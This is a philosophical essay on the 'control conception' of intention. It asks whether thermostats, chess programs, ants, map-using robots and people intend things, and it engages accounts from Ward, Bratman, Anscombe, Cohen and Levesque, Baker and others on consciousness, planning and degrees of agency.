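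On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. A contribution is specific, roughly, if small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, since they contribute to many other actions in the same way. The different behaviours need only be possible, so a brain state that had always produced the same kind of grasp would still represent grasping if it would produce another kind after the person lost a finger.

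Ward's closest example to a thermostat is the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine. The angle of the arms opens or closes a valve through a single linkage, so in her view the angle does not represent the valve's opening. A thermostat setting is specific, because turning it up by a degree makes the room a degree warmer, but it works through a single switch, which suggests that it fails the second half of the test. Because the switch has two positions, though, a critic could say that the thermostat keeps the room at 20°C through two behaviours, heating when the room is cold and not heating when it is warm.

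Ward discusses a similar difficulty about the heart, which can pump at 80 or 90 beats a minute. If those are different behaviours, the heartbeat counts as a representation after all. She sketches two replies. The first lets the purpose of the explanation decide how finely to divide behaviours, but then whether something is a representation depends on who is explaining what. The second counts two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. The second reply does not help with the thermostat, because a boiler treats "on" and "off" differently.

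A better test is to block the current route to the target and see whether the state produces another, as in the case of the lost finger. A cook who finds the shop shut can ask a neighbour. McCarthy's thermostat had no alternative when the valve stuck. By this test, a thermostat setting does not represent its target, and neither does the number 10 in the program of a robot that halves its distance to a 10 m mark. If somebody builds a wall at 8 m, the robot will keep walking into it.

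### Requiring many routes to the same result

Although Ward's account depends on flexibility, flexibility without representation does not separate an intention from a thermostat setting. The cybernetic theorists relied on flexibility alone in their tests of plasticity and persistence. A falcon chasing its prey, Tugby's example, passes both tests. So does a thermostat, which brings a room to 20°C from 12°C or from 17°C and compensates for an open window. The cybernetic theorists welcomed that result, but here it brings the objection back.

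Flexibility also leaves the target unclear when a system fails. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole, but nothing comes out. The cat would have chased a mouse, but it would also have gone after a bowl of cream, so what it would have done does not settle what it was crouching for. On the control conception, the cat's goal depends on the state that controlled its crouch. This requires an account of what that state was aimed at, which Ward provides.

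Ansgar Beckermann proposed a stricter kind of flexibility in a 1988 essay, reprinted in Beckermann (2012), *Aufsätze Band 1 Philosophie des Geistes*. He imagined a wheeled machine with a ring of 24 light sensors that turns until its front sensor gives the strongest signal. If somebody lifts it off the floor, its wheels keep turning until the battery runs out. If somebody puts it on a disc that rotates against it at the same speed, it turns forever without facing the light, although it could have kept still and let the disc bring it round. Its movements usually make it face the light, but that effect is not why it makes them.

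Beckermann thought that a system with genuine wants must choose its behaviour because the behaviour will bring about its goal. He sketched a system that could do this, with three possible movements and an internal model of its surroundings. It uses the model to predict the result of the first movement and checks whether that would achieve its goal. If so, it makes the movement. If not, it checks the second and then the third. If none would work, it does nothing.

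Requiring a system to foresee errors would exclude thermostats, but the control conception does not require this if the system can correct errors once they occur. Suppose a heating controller switches on an electric heater whenever the boiler has run for an hour without effect. It predicts nothing, yet it detects a failure and tries another way to reach the same temperature. If the controller can also give up, its setting probably has to count as an intention under the control conception, though an extremely thin one. McCarthy's reply is therefore partly right, although an ordinary thermostat's setting still does not qualify.

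The correction clause rules out another of Beckermann's machines, which wanders, turning at random, and stops when it happens to reach its goal. No single obstacle prevents it from getting there, but its turns do not depend on how far it is from the goal.

If there are thin cases, having an intention is a matter of degree. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2026), in *The structure of intentional action*, try to measure the degree from behaviour, using five quantities. The first, which they call conflict, is the uncertainty that remains about the next action *A* when one knows the state of the environment *E*:

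*H*(*A* | *E*) = −Σ *p*(*a*, *e*) log₂ *p*(*a* | *e*)

McCarthy's thermostat leaves the heating as it was when the room is within a degree of the setting. Suppose the room is in that band half the time, and the heating is on in half of those cases. Outside the band the temperature determines the output, so the average uncertainty about the output, given the temperature, is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 bits. A machine that rolls a die to choose among six actions scores log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, but it plainly does not have five times as much intention. Pandžić and colleagues therefore deny that any single measure is enough. Their other four measures concern resistance to distracting cues, memory for past actions, independence from any single stimulus, and sensitivity to complex patterns. The measures could help to rank systems, but they leave out the internal state, so a high score would not show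 that an internal state was in control.

### Is attention what is missing?

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is complicated, but Simon attributed this to the obstacles on the beach, not to complexity in the ant. Bello and Bridewell (2017) begin *There Is No Agency Without Attention* with this ant. They grant that it appears to have a goal and shows control, but they think calling it an intelligent agent would be "overzealous anthropomorphism".

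The control conception distinguishes three grades of control. Thermostats and autopilots have the lowest, since they respond in fixed ways to a fixed set of variables. A thirsty deer that smells a bear has more, because it can evaluate what might happen. A person has the highest, because they can also think about rules explicitly and stay committed to a course of action. For example, a hungry man without his wallet may want to take a sandwich from a shop counter, remember that this would be stealing, and offer to pay later.

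Bello and Bridewell argue that attention explains these differences. A thermostat needs no attention. The deer uses attention to compare alternatives, but its surroundings largely determine what it attends to. People can also control their own attention, for example by avoiding a café that sells doughnuts when they have decided to eat healthily.

This is a good argument against equating control with agency, but it does not refute the control conception. Bello and Bridewell credit the ant with control, and they end by restating their claim as "there is no human-level agency without control of attention". They also say that their account does not yet explain how considered actions turn into intentions. Their most striking case is Kenneth Parks, who drove to his in-laws' house while sleepwalking, killed his mother-in-law, and was acquitted. The control conception allows that some internal state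 was guiding Parks's driving, without implying that he was responsible for what he did.

Attention may still help a person's intention sustain behaviour, as it does for the student who stops noticing the video game. A thermostat responds to only one thing, so nothing can distract it.

### Five systems compared

The comparison below adds the blocked-route test to the six clauses and includes a chess program that chooses each move afresh from the position on the board. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously* finds no guidance or monitoring in AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, because it makes each move in isolation and stores no commitment to a later one. That is a good reason to deny that such a program intends, say, to attack on the left over the next ten moves. But the program does get feedback on its goal of winning, because it evaluates every new position and so has an up-to-date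 estimate of how well it is doing. This feedback does not require a memory of earlier moves, so the table scores the goal of winning.

Desert ants appear to keep a running estimate of the direction and distance of the nest. The table's entry for the ant depends on it keeping such an estimate, since its path alone does not show whether it has a suitable internal state. The wheeled robot has a map and a destination. It measures its position, plans another route if a door is shut, and stops when it arrives or runs out of routes. It meets every clause, so on the control conception it intends to reach its destination.

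| | Thermostat | Chess program | Ant | Wheeled robot with a map | Human reaching for a cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Yes, the setting | Yes, its standard for evaluating positions | Probably, its estimate of where the nest is | Yes, the stored destination | Yes |
| Target | A temperature | Winning | The nest | A place on the map | Holding the cup |
| Starts and sustains behaviour | Yes | Yes, afresh at each move | Yes | Yes | Yes |
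| Keeps account of progress | Of the temperature, but not of whether its own actions work | Yes, from the current position | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects behaviour | Yes, by one means only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ends on success or giving up | No | When the game ends | On reaching the nest | Yes | Yes |
| Finds another route when one is blocked | No | Yes | Yes, round obstacles | Yes | Yes |

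## Why the definition does not require consciousness

The control conception does not require a system to experience anything. The wheeled robot with a map meets all six clauses, but many people would refuse to say that it intends to go anywhere, because they doubt that it has experiences. They think it lacks phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, from the inside, to be in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts phenomenal consciousness with what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, reflection and the control of action. The control conception requires a little access, since information about progress has to reach whatever corrects the behaviour.

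People who link intention with consciousness may mean (1) that every intention is conscious, (2) that only a conscious subject can have intentions, even if some of them are unconscious, or (3) only that consciousness helps an agent carry out its intentions. The control conception is incompatible with the first two claims but compatible with the third. Consciousness may help in the way that good eyesight helps someone carry a full cup, without being part of what it is to intend to carry it.

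A woman who has decided to visit Rome in May still intends to go while she is in a dreamless sleep. So anyone who says that every intention is conscious probably means that the person who has it could become conscious of it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which argues that the meaning of words depends on speakers' intentions, takes a similar position. It allows that speakers can have implicit intentions they could not put into words, but denies that these are "sub-personal", Daniel Dennett's term for processes wholly inaccessible to consciousness, such as digestion. On the control conception, however, a state that plays the right role in control is an intention even if whoever has it could never become aware of it. Defenders of this conception therefore need another explanation of why digestion does not involve intentions.

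### Guidance without awareness

Pacherie's *Conscious Intentions* describes a 1991 study in which Castiello and colleagues asked participants to grasp a target as quickly as possible. On some trials the target shifted after the hand had started moving. Participants had to correct their movement and shout "Tah!" when they became aware of the shift. Their hands began to correct more than 300 milliseconds before they shouted. But it takes time to shout after noticing something, so participants may have been aware of the shift for part of that interval.

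In 2000 Pisella and colleagues told participants to stop moving if the target changed location, but for about 200 milliseconds the participants could not help correcting towards the new location. In another experiment, a green and a red target appeared together and participants had to point at the green one. On some trials the colours swapped just as the hand began to move. This time, participants told to stop showed no automatic correction, and those told to correct took significantly longer to complete the movement. Pacherie infers that people correct automatically for changes of position but need intentional control to correct for changes of colour.

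For those 200 milliseconds, something steered the hand towards a target the person was trying not to reach. Pacherie attributes guidance at this level to motor intentions, and holds that people cannot always become conscious of their contents. If she is right, some intentions are unconscious. A critic could reply that the participant had one intention, a conscious one, and that a fast mechanism outside it briefly interfered. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) suggests that awareness of the intentions behind one's behaviour may be what distinguishes intentional action from other voluntary behaviour. The experiments are good evidence of control without awareness, but more precise timing would not settle whether the controlling state is an intention.

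The reaching experiments cannot test the claim that only a conscious subject can have intentions, because all the participants were conscious people who had consciously set out to reach for something.

Other evidence shows that the feeling of acting is an unreliable guide to what controls a movement. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes neurosurgical patients who felt an urge to move when researchers stimulated their supplementary motor areas, although nothing moved. Stimulating the primary motor cortex could instead make patients move, but the movement seemed to them to come from outside. People with Tourette's syndrome often experience their tics as unwilled, although the tics involve brain areas that normally produce voluntary movements. The psychologist Daniel Wegner found that people sometimes say they started an action that someone else produced.

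Researchers have also looked for a measure that does not depend on what people say. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the interval seems shorter to them than it is. The effect disappears if something else moves their finger, so many experimenters treat it as a sign of agency. But some recent studies have found a similar effect where one event physically causes another and nobody intends anything.

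### Baker's argument from the first person

The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, gave an argument that would rule out intentions in any machine:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. Therefore machines are not agents.

Baker takes her account of intending from Hector-Neri Castañeda. On this account, to intend something is to be disposed to think, with endorsement, a thought such as "I shall do A". She argues that no name or description can replace the "I" in such a thought. In her example, kidnappers knock out a millionaire, J. Johnson, and leave him by a road in Vermont with no memory of his life. He finds work on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire. He now believes that J. Johnson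 is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Later he wins the lottery on the day he reads that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. He then believes that he himself is wealthy, but not that J. Johnson is. Since he can have either belief without the other, they are different beliefs.

The difference affects how a person acts. If J. Johnson read that J. Johnson had to sign a document by noon to save the business, he would not look for a pen unless he realised that he was J. Johnson.

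Baker grants for the sake of argument that computers' internal states have content, but she denies that a computer shows a first-person perspective by printing "I", any more than a bottle of poison does when its label reads "Don't drink me". A program applies rules to individual items of information, and in her view no rule leads from facts about somebody to the thought "that person is me". Oedipus, for example, knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he did not conclude that he had killed Laius. She argues that if even people who already think of themselves as "I" have no rule for this step, a programmer can hardly write one that creates the first-person perspective from nothing.

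This sets a higher standard than phenomenal consciousness. Baker accepts that something could be conscious without being self-conscious, and her premises imply that such a thing could not act. Her view rests on the idea that agency and first-person thinking cannot be understood separately, which philosophers have claimed "often, and for a long time", according to *Agency and the First Person*.

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) rejects the premise that forming an intention requires an irreducible first-person perspective. He advises AI researchers against responding instead that robots are conscious. On Davidson's causal theory, for example, a woman flips a light switch because of her desire and her belief, and the explanation does not mention "I". Baker could object that the belief must be one the woman would express as "By flipping this I will light the room". Berkich replies that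 she need only believe *of herself* that her flipping it will light the room, which requires her to represent herself but not to be self-conscious.

As it stands, this reply is too weak. J. Johnson also has beliefs of himself, since he is the missing millionaire he reads about, but these beliefs would not get him to look for a pen. He lacks a link between the person in the newspaper and the hand he can move. A machine can have such a link. For example, a robot's map can contain a marker for its own position, which its sensors update and its motors use. Baker may be right that nobody could infer this link from facts about the robot, but nobody needs to, because engineers can build it in. She would probably deny that this amounts to a first-person perspective, but it is enough for the robot to control its own movements.

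Berkich also imagines Thog, a caveman who would be eaten by a saber-toothed tiger if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing. This example is less persuasive, because Baker had already said that people need not put their intentions into words, and having a disposition to think something takes no time.

Baker later dropped her requirement of self-consciousness but still required a conscious subject. Berkich describes her distinction between a robust first-person perspective, which only persons have, and a rudimentary one, which infants and many animals also have. A dog that wants a bone and digs where she buried it reasons from her own point of view without any concept of herself. Baker counts this as a minimal kind of agency, though even a rudimentary perspective involves consciousness.

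Berkich also criticizes Baker's idea of programming as too narrow. It fits a toy car he remembers, whose route depended on the notches in a plastic disk. Machines can now gather information that no programmer supplied, as if the car could detect obstacles with an echo-locator and cut its own notches to avoid them. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, but the rovers made maps and chose their own routes, which Berkich calls "intention-formation of the crudest sort". These examples show that programmers do not determine everything a machine does, but they do not refute Baker's point about "I", because a rover could learn any number of facts about a certain rover without representing that rover as itself.

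### Derived and intrinsic content

An intention must have a target, and some philosophers argue that nothing inside a machine is really about anything. They call the property of being about something intentionality, and beliefs and perceptions have it as well as intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, distinguishes intrinsic from derived intentionality. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard is about a dog for that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a number in a robot's memory would be a destination for its engineers but not for the robot.

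Keshet argues that only an agent that can make commitments is morally responsible for anything, and that making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. In his view, language models have neither. They learn statistical regularities in text, and usually choose each token by a random draw weighted by the probabilities they have computed. He writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The control conception is consistent with this, because random changes in behaviour do not count as corrections. But the randomness of the draw does not rule out an internal state that controls the probabilities.

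A functionalist would answer that a state gets its content from its role in the system. The thermometer does nothing with its reading, whereas the robot's stored destination determines where it turns and when it stops, and would do so even if no one could read its memory. Keshet replies that functional equivalence in "input–output behavior" does not make a system's states meaningful for the system. That is a good reply to someone who judges by behaviour alone, but the control conception also requires a particular internal organisation. The remaining disagreement is about what "meaningful for the system" means. The robot's destination qualifies if the phrase means that the system uses the state to guide itself. If it means that the system experiences the state as meaningful, Keshet is assuming the point in dispute, that intentions need a conscious subject.

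Keshet has a stronger argument about language models specifically. A model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words, without any contact with the things they stand for. He adds that models which also process images or sound still rely too heavily on text. This is a serious reason to doubt that a language model could have an intention about a cup, for example, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could intend to end a sentence with a particular word, because that word is itself text.

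Even if a model's words have content, this does not show that the model has intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language to these models. According to Millikan, a linguistic form is about something when it performs its function through a mapping onto the world. Grindrod argues that language models use such a mapping when they produce words. The paper points out that the theory does not address whether they do so intentionally.

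### What conscious control is for

Consciousness may still play a large role in human intentions. On Pacherie's account, people need conscious control when errors are too large to correct automatically and when levels of control represent an action differently. In the experiment with coloured targets, the level that guides the hand seems not to register colour and to use position instead. When the targets swap colours, position indicates the wrong target, and conscious control has to intervene.

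Pacherie thinks that conscious control is useful even to someone acting alone, though a sceptic could say that such cases are rare. She thinks its main benefit comes when people act together. She describes a study by Herbert Clark in which two people assembling a TV stand kept proposing next steps and accepting or changing each other's proposals. You can only tell a partner what you intend if you are aware of it. Pacherie speculates that conscious control became established because it made such cooperation possible, and that conscious control of one's own actions may be a by-product. She calls this a "creation myth" and says she is not sure whether conscious intentions evolved for this purpose.

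The benefits she describes seem to depend mainly on access. One level of control has to find out that another has failed, and a partner has to be able to report a plan. Two warehouse robots could send each other their planned routes and avoid a collision, whether or not either of them felt anything. (Whether language models can report their own states accurately is a separate question.)

Shepherd gives feelings a more direct role. In *Salvaging the “sense of agency”*, he argues that the mind monitors how well an action is going, which produces feelings of fluency, control or reliability, and how much it costs, which produces feelings of effort or strain. These feelings help people to control their behaviour flexibly. For example, a waiter whose arm begins to strain may put the tray down before he drops it. *Intention, Control, and the Feeling of Commitment* (2026), which Shepherd wrote with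 Andrea Rivadulla-Duró, adds the feeling of commitment to the discussion of intention. The question for the control conception is whether such feelings contribute to control in a way that the underlying monitoring could not without them. If they do, a machine without feelings would need some substitute to control its behaviour as flexibly as people do.

In *Conscious Intentions*, a commentary on Pacherie's paper, Dreßing questions whether conscious intentions cause anything. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the brain state underlying a conscious intention is enough to move the hand, and the conscious intention seems to have no causal role. This is a problem for the claim that consciousness helps, but it does not threaten the control conception if an intention is the physical state that does the controlling. A functionalist who treats the intention as something beyond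 that physical state faces the same difficulty as Pacherie.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the wheeled robot has experiences. They can still shut a door in front of it, change its stored destination, and agree about what it does next. On the control conception, the results are evidence about whether the robot intends to reach a particular room, so the engineers can investigate its intentions without settling whether it is conscious. This fits the advice in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) to reserve words like "intention" for carefully specified functional roles, although the paper also denies that language models have phenomenal consciousness or unified intentions. The engineers' results would not rule out experiences, and anyone who thinks that moral status depends on experience would have to investigate separately whether the robot has any.

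## Why the definition does not require full agency

The control conception does not require full agency, meaning the capacities of a reflective adult. A woman who intends to fly home on Sunday arranges the rest of her weekend around the flight, knows what she is doing without having to find out, and can say why she is going. The control conception requires none of these abilities, though some of the best-known theories of intention are about them. Someone who accepts that a robot could intend something without having experiences may therefore still think that intending takes more than control.

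### Bratman on plans

The planning conception starts from intentions for the future and the question of why people form them. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it before the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

His example is his own intention, while staying at a hotel, to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Because he has this intention, he needs to work out how to get to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing prices. He could take a cab or a bus after seeing his friend, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His existing intentions thus determine what he needs to decide and limit the options he considers.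 He reasons this way because his plans must be consistent with one another and with his beliefs, and because he must settle on the means in time. If he reached Sunday evening with no idea how to get to the airport, his planning would be at fault even if a stranger then offered him a lift.

Intentions also resist reconsideration, which Bratman calls "a defining feature of intention". Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre. On the way he learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. If he were choosing from scratch, he might prefer the quartet. But thinking it over takes time, and he may have arranged the rest of his evening around the theatre. If the benefit of switching is smaller than the trouble of reconsidering, it is reasonable for him to go to the theatre. So his earlier decision can make it reasonable to do something that his present desires and beliefs alone would not favour.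 Bratman thinks that habits, rather than calculation, usually determine which news makes people reconsider. But if the man learns that the theatre has closed, he has to reconsider.

### Anscombe on the question "Why?"

Anscombe's *Intention* starts from action and counts an action as intentional if a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the one that asks for the person's reason. If a colleague asks a woman why she is carrying a cup across the room, she can answer, "To bring you coffee." If he asks why she is waking the baby next door, and she had no idea that anyone could hear her steps, the question does not apply in the same way. The same walk is therefore intentional under the description "carrying a cup across the room" but not under the description "waking the baby."

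She also knows, without watching her legs, that she is crossing the room. Anscombe calls this non-observational knowledge. It alone does not distinguish intentional actions from involuntary movements, because people know some of their involuntary movements this way too. Someone falling asleep may feel her leg jerk and know without looking that it moved. But she does not know in the same way what caused the jerk, and she had no reason for it.

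Anscombe has less need than Bratman for a separate theory of intentions for the future. If someone asks a man why he is filling the kettle, he might say "I'm making coffee" or "I'm going to make coffee". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she denies a sharp distinction between these two kinds of answer.

### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put parts of Bratman's theory into formal logic. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted principles that could specify how artificial agents should work and that would also roughly describe human action. Their central notion is the persistent goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out three conditions for it. In a shorter notation than theirs, B(*φ*) means that the agent believes that *φ*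 is true, C(*φ*) that the agent has chosen a future in which *φ* comes true later, and PG(*φ*) that the agent has *φ* as a persistent goal:

PG(*φ*) ≡ C(*φ*) ∧ B(¬*φ*) ∧ [(B(*φ*) ∨ B(□¬*φ*)) before ¬C(*φ*)]

Suppose Nadia has a letter to post, and let *φ* be "the letter is in the postbox". The first part requires that she has chosen a future in which the letter gets into the postbox later. The second requires that she believes it is not there yet. The third requires commitment, meaning that she keeps her choice until she comes to believe either that the letter is in the postbox or that it never will be (□¬*φ*, where □ means "always").

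If her flatmate posts the letter on his way to work, Nadia's goal comes true although she has done nothing. An intention to act is therefore a special kind of persistent goal. Where *a* is the action of posting the letter,

Intends(*a*) ≡ PG(Done(B(Happens(*a*))?; *a*))

The question mark marks a condition that must hold at that point, and the semicolon means "and then". So Nadia intends to post the letter if she has a persistent goal of having posted it immediately after believing she was about to. Her flatmate's help does not achieve this goal. She also does not achieve it if the letter sticks to the back of another and she posts both without noticing, because she did not believe she was about to post it.

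Wooldridge and Jennings's summary, *Cohen and Levesque – intention*, lists seven properties that the theory is meant to capture. One is that agents track the success of their intentions and tend to try again if they fail. The definition captures this property. If the postbox is full, Nadia knows that the letter is not in it but still thinks she can post it. Neither condition for giving up holds, so she keeps the goal and can look for another postbox. But this tracking happens between attempts. The definition doesn't describe how she adjusts her hand to get the letter through the slot, which is the sort of correction the control conception is about.

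Critics have also objected that the theory makes people too stubborn. In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh (1991) imagines Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises how unpleasant the training would be. The theory lets him give up only if he has gone to Mars or believes he never could, and neither is true. Cohen and Levesque later let an agent drop a goal when the reason for it lapses, but Joe still has his reason, which is to become famous as a pioneer of space travel. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call the original, stricter kind of commitment "fanatical".

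Another of Singh's objections, which Creel and colleagues discuss, matters more for the control conception. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps a goal for ever. Suppose Nadia has a persistent goal, never comes to believe that it is impossible, and is never wrong in believing that it has come true. She must eventually drop the goal, and she can do so only if she believes that it has come true or never will. She must therefore come to believe that it has come true, and she will be right. The theory thus guarantees that she succeeds, however improbable the goal, without requiring her to do anything. Creel and colleagues respond by adding an assumption that agents do not procrastinate for ever. Unless Nadia concludes that her goal is impossible, she must at some point form a stronger intention, which includes the belief that she is now doing something that will achieve the goal. This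 is an improvement, but the formula still leaves out the claim that her commitment causes the action, which a control theorist would regard as the main thing to say about an intention.

### Acting without a plan

The control theorist's first reply to these richer accounts is that many creatures guide what they do without long-range plans. A baby who crawls round a cushion to reach a ball is not filling in the details of a plan for the afternoon. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes a cat that is stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches. The cat gives up, lies down in the sun and watches to see whether the dog moves away. O'Brien supposes that the cat does not think of the dog as a reason to retreat and cannot compare several options. She contrasts it with a child who reaches for an apple, sees her friend frown, thinks that it would be wrong to take it and decides to leave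 it. One could define intentional agents so as to exclude the cat, but O'Brien suggests using the ability to recognise reasons and make decisions to mark off kinds of intentional agent within a larger category. (She also suggests, tentatively, that everything in the category has experiences, which the control conception denies.)

Anscombe partly supports the control theorist here, since she held that animals have intentions. Wittgenstein had treated a cat's stalking of a bird as the natural expression of an intention. Anscombe objected to the word "expression", because she thought that expressing an intention depends on conventions such as those of language. *Anscombe on Animal Intention* (Gustafsson 2012) interprets her as saying that animals manifest their intentions in what they do, while only language users express them. If animals do have intentions, the ability to answer the question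 "Why?" cannot be necessary for having one, although it may be central to how people have them.

Adults often act without plans too. O'Brien mentions a person who whistles while working and another who scratches out the eyes in a photograph of a rival. Both behave purposefully, perhaps without a purpose in mind. Singh's chapter *Intentions* gives an example that is harder to dispute. A man who intends to load a photocopier has to pick up some packet of paper, and he picks one deliberately, although he had no earlier intention to take that particular packet. On the control conception, he has an intention about that packet as soon as he begins to reach for it.

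The second reply is that planning depends on states that control conduct. Suppose Bratman plans to take a cab at 6 p.m. When he sees that it is six, something has to get him out to the street, or the plan is useless. Bratman agrees that for planning to work well, "one's prior intentions will normally control one's conduct" when the time comes. *Rational Planning Agency*, his 2017 article on the norms of planning, also includes guiding action among the things that plans do.

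This argument shows that planners need control, but not that control is enough for intention. Support for that further claim has to come from the examples of the cat and the baby. Anyone who denies that the cat intends to catch the pigeon needs another word for the state that keeps it stalking, and will then find the same kind of state in an adult who reaches for a packet of paper.

### Is a controlling state only an urge?

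A planning theorist can answer that such a state, without commitment, already has a name: an urge. Suppose a man has resolved not to scratch a mosquito bite but scratches it anyway. He pushes his sleeve out of the way, searches for the right spot and stops when the itching stops. The state that produces his scratching meets all six clauses, but he would say that he gave in to an urge and that he intended not to scratch.

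The control conception can partly explain the case of a man who has resolved not to scratch an itch. An urge he resists does not control what he does, so the urge alone is not an intention. If he gives in, a defender can say that he intended to scratch for a few seconds, contrary to his resolution. People say much the same about a dieter who walks to the kitchen, finds the ice cream and eats it, since she eats it intentionally despite her resolution. This description is harder to accept if the man is absorbed in a book and does not notice his hand moving. A defender then has to accept that he has an intention he is unaware of, as Pacherie does for motor intentions.

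The conception also includes some commitment already, because an intention has to sustain behaviour until it succeeds or the system gives up. If the baby turns towards every new toy that comes into view, nothing is sustaining its progress towards the ball. Singh offers a way to measure persistence of this kind. He writes Commits(*x*, *p*, *c*) for an agent *x* who is committed to achieving *p* to level *c*, where *c* is roughly how much effort the agent is prepared to spend, and he defines intention from it:

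Intends(*x*, *p*) ≡ ∃*c* > 0 : Commits(*x*, *p*, *c*)

Commitment comes in degrees, but an intention is either present or absent. Suppose a traveller thinks that being at the airport by 6 p.m. is worth $50 of trouble. When the first taxi drives past, she walks to a better corner and tries again without reconsidering whether to go. Once her efforts have cost her well over $50, she reconsiders. This limit lets her persist without going as far as hijacking a bus, which is Singh's example of over-commitment. But it also makes commitment rather easy to have. A heating controller that shuts off after an hour without any rise in temperature has something very like a level of commitment, fixed in advance at an hour's fuel. So if "commitment" means only persistence up to a limit, it does not distinguish an intention from an urge.

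Bratman means more by it than the six clauses cover. The man with the bite has a resolution and an urge that cannot both succeed, and the clauses allow him to have both. On the planning conception, such a conflict is a fault when both states are intentions, as with the clashing intentions about lunch and leaving town in Williams's example. This is a real difference between planning intentions and controlling states, but it may be a difference in how well an agent manages its intentions. Singh's chapter treats persistence this way, as a constraint on how rational agents revise their intentions rather than as part of what the word means. He also argues that a theory of intentions should cover systems that mostly react to their surroundings without explicit plans, although he agrees with Bratman that intentions for the future are the primary kind. Singh's approach fits the way people describe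 a fickle friend, as someone who keeps changing his intentions rather than someone who has none.

The rejoinder is harder to answer for a system that decides afresh at every moment. Singh points out that if an agent always works out what would be best now, its intentions make no difference. The chess program that chooses each move from the current position is such a system. Its standard for evaluating positions controls its moves, but that standard resembles a permanent desire more than a decision. A defender of the control conception would do well to concede this case and require that an intention select one of several targets the system could pursue. The robot with a map would still qualify, since its stored destination is one of many places it could go. The cat would too, because it could chase the pigeon or lie in the sun. The chess program can only try to win, so its goal would no longer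 count as an intention.

### Degrees of agency

Some recent philosophers avoid drawing a single line between agents and everything else. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, or seeking certain states and maintaining them when something interferes
- autonomy, or acting without someone else's prompting and learning about the world
- efficacy, or affecting the world without someone else's help
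- planning over long periods
- intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons

Dung thinks goal-directedness is basic, because a system without any is not an agent at all. A robot that moved at random might need no help, but its independence would serve no purpose. The other four dimensions can vary separately. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving their eyes lacks efficacy but can score highly on everything else.

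On Dung's account, a system that has control without planning is therefore an agent, with some goal-directedness but a score of zero on planning and intentionality. Even the robot with a map might score zero on planning, although it works out its own routes, because Dung counts only a learned sensitivity to means and ends. A route-finding program that an engineer wrote by hand would not qualify.

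Dung's threshold for goal-directedness is lower than the control conception's, because it depends on whether describing a system as having goals helps to predict its behaviour. Bacteria meet it because they reliably avoid harmful substances, whether or not anything in them represents a target. His higher grade concerns internal organisation. A system under goal-directed control represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, whereas a system under habitual control has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists test for the difference by making an outcome less valuable. When a rat no longer wants the food it learned to press a lever for, it stops pressing if its control is goal-directed and carries on if it is acting from habit.

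Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, assess agency by seven capacities and count a sponge larva as a low-level agent. The larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to attach itself. Their list treats planning and self-monitoring as one capacity, but the control conception needs to separate them because a system can monitor how it is doing without planning.

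Dung and Chai and Railton mostly rate capacities one at a time. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, asks whether a system's goals work together. For example, he wants both to eat and to keep his friends' good opinion, so he avoids gorging himself at a buffet. If he weighed these goals differently from one moment to the next, he would keep undoing what he had just done. Shea argues that behavioural definitions of agency already require some coherence, because only a fairly coherent pattern of behaviour supports talk of goals. Definitions based on internal representations, like the control conception's definition of intention, have to add coherence as a separate requirement.

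Suppose a robot stands halfway between a charging point at 0 m and a parcel at 10 m. Its two stored targets take turns controlling it, and it moves 1 m at each step. It goes to 6 m, back to 5 m, then to 6 m again, and never reaches either one. Either target alone would have got it to its destination. Shea's account ranks this robot low, although each controlling state looks good on its own. But a simple rule, such as finishing one job before starting the next, would fix the problem. So a system can have the coherence that Shea wants without long-range planning, and a system with only one goal hardly needs a mechanism for it. Shea adds that the risk of incoherence grows as control mechanisms become more complicated.

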